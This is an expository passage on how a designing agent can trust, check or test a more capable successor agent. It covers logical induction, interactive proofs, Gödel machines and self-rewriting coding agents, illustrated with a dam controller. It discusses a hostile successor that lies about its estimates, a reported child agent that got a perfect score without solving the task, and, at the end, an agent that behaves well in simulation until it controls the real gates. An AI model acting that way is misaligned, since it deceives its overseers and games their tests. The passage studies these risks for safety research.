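| B, with A's goal | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 | 0.75 |
| B, wanting A to lose | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.35 |

The hostile B has the same estimates as the friendly one, and A can totally trust those estimates. But the hostile B takes the safe option when it thinks the bet would win, and takes the bet when it thinks the bet would lose.

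If B judges correctly with probability q, A's expected value is 0.3 + 0.5q with a friendly B and 0.8 − 0.5q with a hostile one. At q = 0.6, a friendly B gives A the same expected value as the safe option, and a hostile B gives 0.1 less. At q = 1, a friendly B gives 0.2 more than the safe option, and a hostile B gives 0.3 less. Above q = 0.6, each 0.1 increase in q adds 0.05 to both the gain from a friendly B and the loss from a hostile one.

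If A is unsure whether B would be friendly, then at q = 0.9 it should build B only if the probability that B is friendly is at least 0.625. This threshold depends on how much A can lose from a bad choice. Suppose that losing the bet yields −10 instead of 0, and that B's judgement is perfect. A friendly B is still worth 0.8, but a hostile one is worth −4.7, so A would need to be more than 96 per cent sure that B is friendly.

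### Estimates that improve with computing time

Total trust describes what A must expect of B, but not why A should expect it. One possible reason is that B has had longer to think. To reason this way, A needs probabilities for facts it could in principle calculate, such as the output of B's forecasting program. A coherent probability distribution can't represent this uncertainty, because it already assigns probability 1 to all such facts.

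*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The method adjusts the prices each day while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

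Suppose the inductor kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.3 for every large n. A trader could sell one share for each digit, taking in $0.30 and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The average profit would be $0.20 per share, and the total would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 0.1, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. The inductor settles on this price long before anyone could calculate most of those digits. Similarly, it could assign a probability to B's decision about gate 3 before B had finished thinking, as the Vingean principle requires.

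Now let A be a logical inductor on day n, and let B be the same inductor on a later day f(n). B is smarter in that its estimates are better, because it has had more computing time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, states a self-trust theorem for this case. Take a sequence of claims φₙ that a program can list quickly, and a sequence of probabilities pₙ. Let wₙ be a weight that depends on B's probability for φₙ. It is 0 if that probability is pₙ or less, rises in a straight line just above pₙ, and is 1 from pₙ + δₙ upwards, where δₙ is a margin above zero. Then

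Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ).

Here Eₙ is A's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

If the weight could only be 0 or 1, and A did not think a weight of 1 too unlikely, we could divide by Eₙ(wₙ) and get

Pₙ(φₙ | B's probability for φₙ is above pₙ) ≳ pₙ.

This is total trust restricted to claims, so A becomes confident in a claim on learning that B is. But the shorter account calls the version without the sloping weight "false and undesirable". To see why, let φₙ be the sentence "B will give this sentence a probability of at most 0.5". If B gives it more than 0.5, the sentence is false, so A should not respond by giving it at least 0.5. Traders keep B's probability very close to 0.5, because they would profit from selling if it were clearly higher and from buying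 if it were clearly lower. With the sloping weight, wₙ is then almost 0, and so are both sides of the inequality. The slope avoids the paradox by allowing a small margin, as Christiano's scheme does.

Total trust covers quantities as well as claims. A related theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues, about the changes an inductor expects in its own estimates, extends self-trust to quantities between 0 and 1. The larger difference is that total trust is about what A expects now, while self-trust is about what happens as n grows without limit.

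### What the limit leaves unprotected

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example sets every probability to 0 on the 23rd day. The inductor recovers, and all the theorems about its long-run behaviour still hold. But if B controls the gates on day 23 and gives "opening gate 3 will flood the valley" a probability of 0, the valley may flood before B recovers.

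Someone could replace the prices on the first million days in the same way. So A can't infer anything about B's estimate for tonight just from knowing that B is a logical inductor. A would also need to know how fast the estimates improve, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on this as poor. They also show that an inductor may reason badly early on. On day 17 it might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12 and ψ alone a probability of 0.01, because it has not yet learned how "and" works for these sentences. Dividing the first by the second would make φ 1,200 per cent probable given ψ, so their definition caps the result at 100 per cent. A's trust in B is itself a conditional belief, so on an early day A may misjudge how reliable B's confidence is.

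### From good estimates to good actions

Accurate estimates do not determine what B will do with them. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. One could add the rule that B takes the action with the highest expected utility, calculated on the assumption that B takes it. But an inductor learns from bets that pay out, and a bet on what would happen if B opened gate 3 pays out only if B opens it. Suppose B starts with the mistaken belief that opening gate 3 would be a disaster, and so never opens it. No trader can then make money by correcting the mistake, and B may keep it forever. B could occasionally open the gate as an experiment, but at a reservoir even one such experiment may do serious damage.

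A second gap remains even if all of B's estimates are right. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent that correctly expected to press red still wanted to rewire its later self, which had the same goal and the same probabilities. The theorem about letting B decide doesn't apply to this game because it assumes that an option is worth the same in a given world whether A or B picks it, whereas the value of pressing a button depends on what the agent does in the other round.

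Self-trust therefore gives A a reason to believe what B believes, but only in the long run, and it gives A no reason to approve of what B does. Demski and colleagues hope to prove that agents based on logical induction tile, and such a proof would have to overcome both limitations.

### Where the evidence could come from

A might get evidence of B's accuracy from B's design. If A can verify that B starts from A's probabilities, revises them only in response to new evidence that it interprets correctly, and remembers everything, A can expect B to be at least as accurate as itself. This works only if B reasons much as A would with the same data, so it doesn't apply to a child that uses a new method of forecasting floods.

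A also has grounds to refuse some designs. Dorst and colleagues prove that A can totally trust B only if A's probabilities are an average of those that B might end up with. If A gives a flood a probability of 0.2, the B that always gives it at least 0.4 fails this test. Total trust also requires that whenever B is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain. Passing these tests is not evidence that B knows anything about floods, but A could look for such evidence by comparing B's past forecasts with what happened.

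Neither kind of evidence shows what B's goal is. The friendly and the hostile child in the betting example make the same estimates, so A can't tell them apart by their accuracy. A needs other evidence, such as the part of B's code that ranks outcomes, or the choices B makes when A can see the results. The post on local trust makes a related distinction between topics, with the example of someone who relies on the Weather Service about rain but ignores its views on share prices. A could likewise rely on B about the river but not about what the town needs.

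If you learn Alice's forecast before you bet, you do better by acting on your own 70 per cent than by letting her bet for you. A could likewise use B as an adviser, hearing its forecasts and then moving the gates itself. This keeps B's goal out of the final choice, but only if B reports its estimates honestly. In the betting example, if a hostile B reports the opposite of what it believes and A believes the report, A's expectation falls to the same 0.35. A may also have no time to listen to B during a flash flood.

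## A child that is checked or tested instead of trusted

A dishonest adviser can do little harm if A can check its advice. Suppose B reports that 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013. Finding these factors by trying the primes in order takes 169 divisions, but A can confirm them with one multiplication. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, multiplying the factors is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find them in general with an ordinary computer. A does not need to know how B found the factors, what logic B uses or what B wants in order to check them.

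Some decisions at the reservoir are similar. If each of four gates can be open or shut in each of the next 24 hours, there are 2⁹⁶ possible schedules, or about 8 × 10²⁸. B may have to search through many of them to find one that keeps the water below the top of the dam for a given forecast. A can check B's schedule by adding the inflow and subtracting the outflow for each hour. But this check covers only the question A asked, so a schedule that passes may still leave the town without water.

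A only accepts B's answers one at a time here. It does not trust B by either the proof test or the preference test, since it has no proof that B is safe and may well want to modify B.

### Questioning a stronger prover

The two factors are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. Some true claims have no known certificate. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A renumbering that works is a certificate that they are isomorphic. Nobody knows whether a short certificate always exists when two graphs are not isomorphic, according to the lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs*. Trying every renumbering is impractical, since 50 points allow about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

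In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have any amount of it and may lie. Suppose B claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. A can check this as follows:

1. A secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. A renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends B the result.
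3. B answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. A compares the answer with the coin.

For example, let graph 1 be a chain with the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let graph 2 be a star with the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. If A sends the lines 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4, B can tell that they came from the star because they all meet at one point. A could also tell with graphs this small, but with thousands of points only B might be able to.

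Now suppose that B is lying and graph 2 is another chain, with the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. Whatever A sends is equally likely to have come from either graph, so B has only a one-in-two chance of answering correctly, even with unlimited computing power. If A runs the test 20 times, with a new coin toss and a new renumbering each time, B's chance of answering correctly every time is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the claim is true, B can answer correctly every time, given enough computing power.

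The method works only if A keeps the coin toss secret, since B would never give a wrong answer if it could see the coin. A must also choose at random. A second set of lecture notes, *zero-knowledge interactive proofs*, points out that without random choices by the verifier, interactive proofs would cover only claims that have certificates anyway.

A gets strong evidence rather than a proof in its own logic. But A never has to assume that whatever B proves is true, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

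### Which claims a parent can check

Interactive proofs exist for a surprisingly large class of questions. They are all the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the question's length, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether, in A's model of the river, some way of operating the gates will keep the dam from overflowing for the next hundred hours, whatever rain falls.

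A can also use the method on B's program before handing over the gates. With a hundred yes-or-no sensors, B can face 2¹⁰⁰ situations, far too many for A to check one by one. But if A could quickly compute B's response to any one situation, a powerful prover could use an interactive proof to defend the claim that B never shuts all the gates at high water. B itself could be the prover. A would learn something about every situation without listing them all or taking B's word for anything.

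The claim must be precise and concern something A has in front of it, such as a graph or a program. Questioning B can't guarantee that its weather forecast will come true or settle what the town needs. Some true claims that a program will never do something, however long it runs, also have no interactive proof, because such claims are undecidable in general.

Checking B's answers one by one also requires A to still exist. If A has rewritten itself as B, nobody is left to toss the coin. B could keep A's checking routine, but the routine would then be part of B, and B could rewrite it. If A instead stays in charge of the gates and uses B only as an adviser, A can safely act only on claims it can check.

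### A machine that proves each rewrite useful

If A will not be around afterwards, it has to do its checking before the rewrite. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that does this. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs. As soon as the search produces a new program together with a proof that

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the present one,

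the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

Continuing with the present program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best choice available. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some routine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

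The proofs start from axioms that the programmers supply. These describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, the possible behaviour of the environment and the utility function, along with the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The machine may replace its axioms or even its utility function, but only after proving from the old axioms that this is useful by the old utility function. All later rewrites therefore depend on the initial axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that these are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them is that the motor of gate 3 never fails, the machine may prove that it can save time by deleting its routine for a jammed gate. It will then lack that routine when the motor fails and the gate jams.

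Schmidhuber considered the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. He answered that the first rewrite happens only if it is provably useful, taking into account all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the new program also acts on proofs from the same axioms, the proof for the first rewrite has to show that those later proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares found the Löbian obstacle at this step.

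In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's first program spends a long time on preparations that bring no reward, although the best policy is simply to keep pressing a lever. The machine can still prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever. Fallenstein and Soares argued that a Gödel machine cannot rule out that continuing with its current program would turn out perfectly, but this one can, because it loses a reward with every further step of preparation. The new program also doesn't act on proofs, so its reliability is not in question, but it is a child whose every action the parent knows in advance.

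Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and thought that people could not do much better. The second claim seems wrong where the Löbian obstacle applies, because people who believe the axioms are sound can approve a copy of the machine running on faster hardware.

For some purposes, a proof may only need to establish a chosen property of the system, such as that no command bypasses the flood alarm, and not that a modification is useful. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying systems attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such a proof is a certificate, so a simple program can check it even if only a far more capable one could have found it.

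### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber preferred proofs to tests because his machine has only one life, and measuring how much reward a new program collects over a lifetime would take all of it. Testing becomes possible if the parent can try out a child on short tasks and start over after each one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, take this approach because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. A new tool might help a programming agent or confuse it, and they see no way to find out except to try. Each agent in their system consists of a language model, which never changes, and Python code that gives the model its tools and procedures. The agents rewrite only the Python code. The system keeps an archive, which at first contains a single simple agent, and repeats these steps:

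1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high test scores and few working children.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children may go on to a larger set.
4. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

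After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the first one:

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to existing Python software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several languages), the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Two comparisons suggest why. When the first agent made all the rewrites, progress soon levelled off, which is evidence that later agents were better at rewriting. When the system kept only the latest working agent, a single bad rewrite made further progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two children that scored below their parents, and a parent that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

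Much of the improvement carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 for the first agent. The same agent, with its design unchanged, scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the first agent.

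The language model stays the same, so these children are smarter mainly because they can make good use of more computation. One learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among the results. In a separate experiment, however, a child got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

### Which child deserves another rewrite

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parent agents largely by their own test scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found that such scores are a poor guide to how good an agent's descendants will become. The correlations for two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, were between 0.27 and 0.44. They instead pooled the test results of an agent and all its descendants, which raised the correlation to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

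To see the difference, take two agents, P and Q, with the same number of children:

| Agent | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 of 50 passed | 60 of 150 passed | 45% |
| Q | 20 of 50 passed | 100 of 150 passed | 60% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour P for the next rewrite, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Q. The Huxley-Gödel Machine still chooses partly at random, especially early on, when it has few results. It also runs tests one at a time, so a child that keeps failing does not use up tests that would be more useful on others.

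The best agent found this way solved 56.67 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, while the two earlier systems reached 50 and 53.33 per cent. Its lead over the better of them is one task in thirty, so the saving in computation may matter more. The new system used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. With a stronger language model, its agent matched the best officially checked results from human-designed agents on a related benchmark.

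Wang and colleagues also prove that a machine could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good the best agent in each line of descent would become. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent's performance counts, and that every test can be repeated under the same conditions. A parent can meet the last two conditions in a simulator but not at a real dam, where an overflow counts whether or not a better agent comes later. Judging a child by its descendants also requires letting it produce descendants before deciding whether it was good.

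In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next rewrite is fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put this procedure into the code that the agents can rewrite. They argue that the older design relies on the tests measuring programming, the same skill an agent needs to rewrite itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at improving its own code. The new system improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older system struggled unless people adapted it to the task.

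Some agents added a lasting memory and a record of their performance. Agents that had developed on robotics and paper reviewing then produced better graders of Olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from their rewriting procedure rather than their skill at the earlier tasks.

In the main experiments, the system chose parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, favoring agents with high scores and few working children. The agents could not change this rule or the way they were tested. Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system could change both. But an agent that could rewrite its own test could raise its score without improving at anything, and its parent could then learn little from the score.

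Other systems allow less testing between versions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

### What a test can establish

Suppose A puts B in charge of a simulated dam and runs it through 300 storms, drawn at random from a large collection, without an overflow. If B failed in 1 per cent of such storms, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A therefore has good evidence that B's failure rate on such storms is below 1 per cent. Testing has an advantage over proof here, because the calculation doesn't depend on B's logic, its computing power or how it makes its estimates. But ruling out rare failures takes many tests. To show with the same confidence that B fails less than once in 100,000 storms, A needs about 300,000 storms without an overflow.

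Choosing the best of many children weakens the evidence from their tests. If A tests twenty children that each fail in 1 per cent of storms, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes all 300 test storms. The Polyglot results seem to show the same effect. The first agent scored about the same on the 50 search tasks as on the full benchmark, but the winner scored 38.0 per cent on the tasks that helped to select it and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. A can correct for this by testing the winner again on new storms.

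Adding more test storms of the same kind does not help if the real ones are different. A collection based on the last century's weather may contain no storm as large as the next one, and a simulator built on A's model of the river shares A's mistakes. Tests also miss any property that A does not score. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and reported no signs of harmful behaviour.

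A also cannot test B in the situation that matters most, when B controls the real gates and A can no longer take them back. A can only simulate this, and B may notice the difference, for example because the simulated gauge never jams. Suppose B wants to store as much water as possible and knows that A will discard any child that lets the simulated dam overflow. B then has a reason to run the simulated dam perfectly until it controls the real one, and its 300 results would look exactly like those of a child that shares A's goal.
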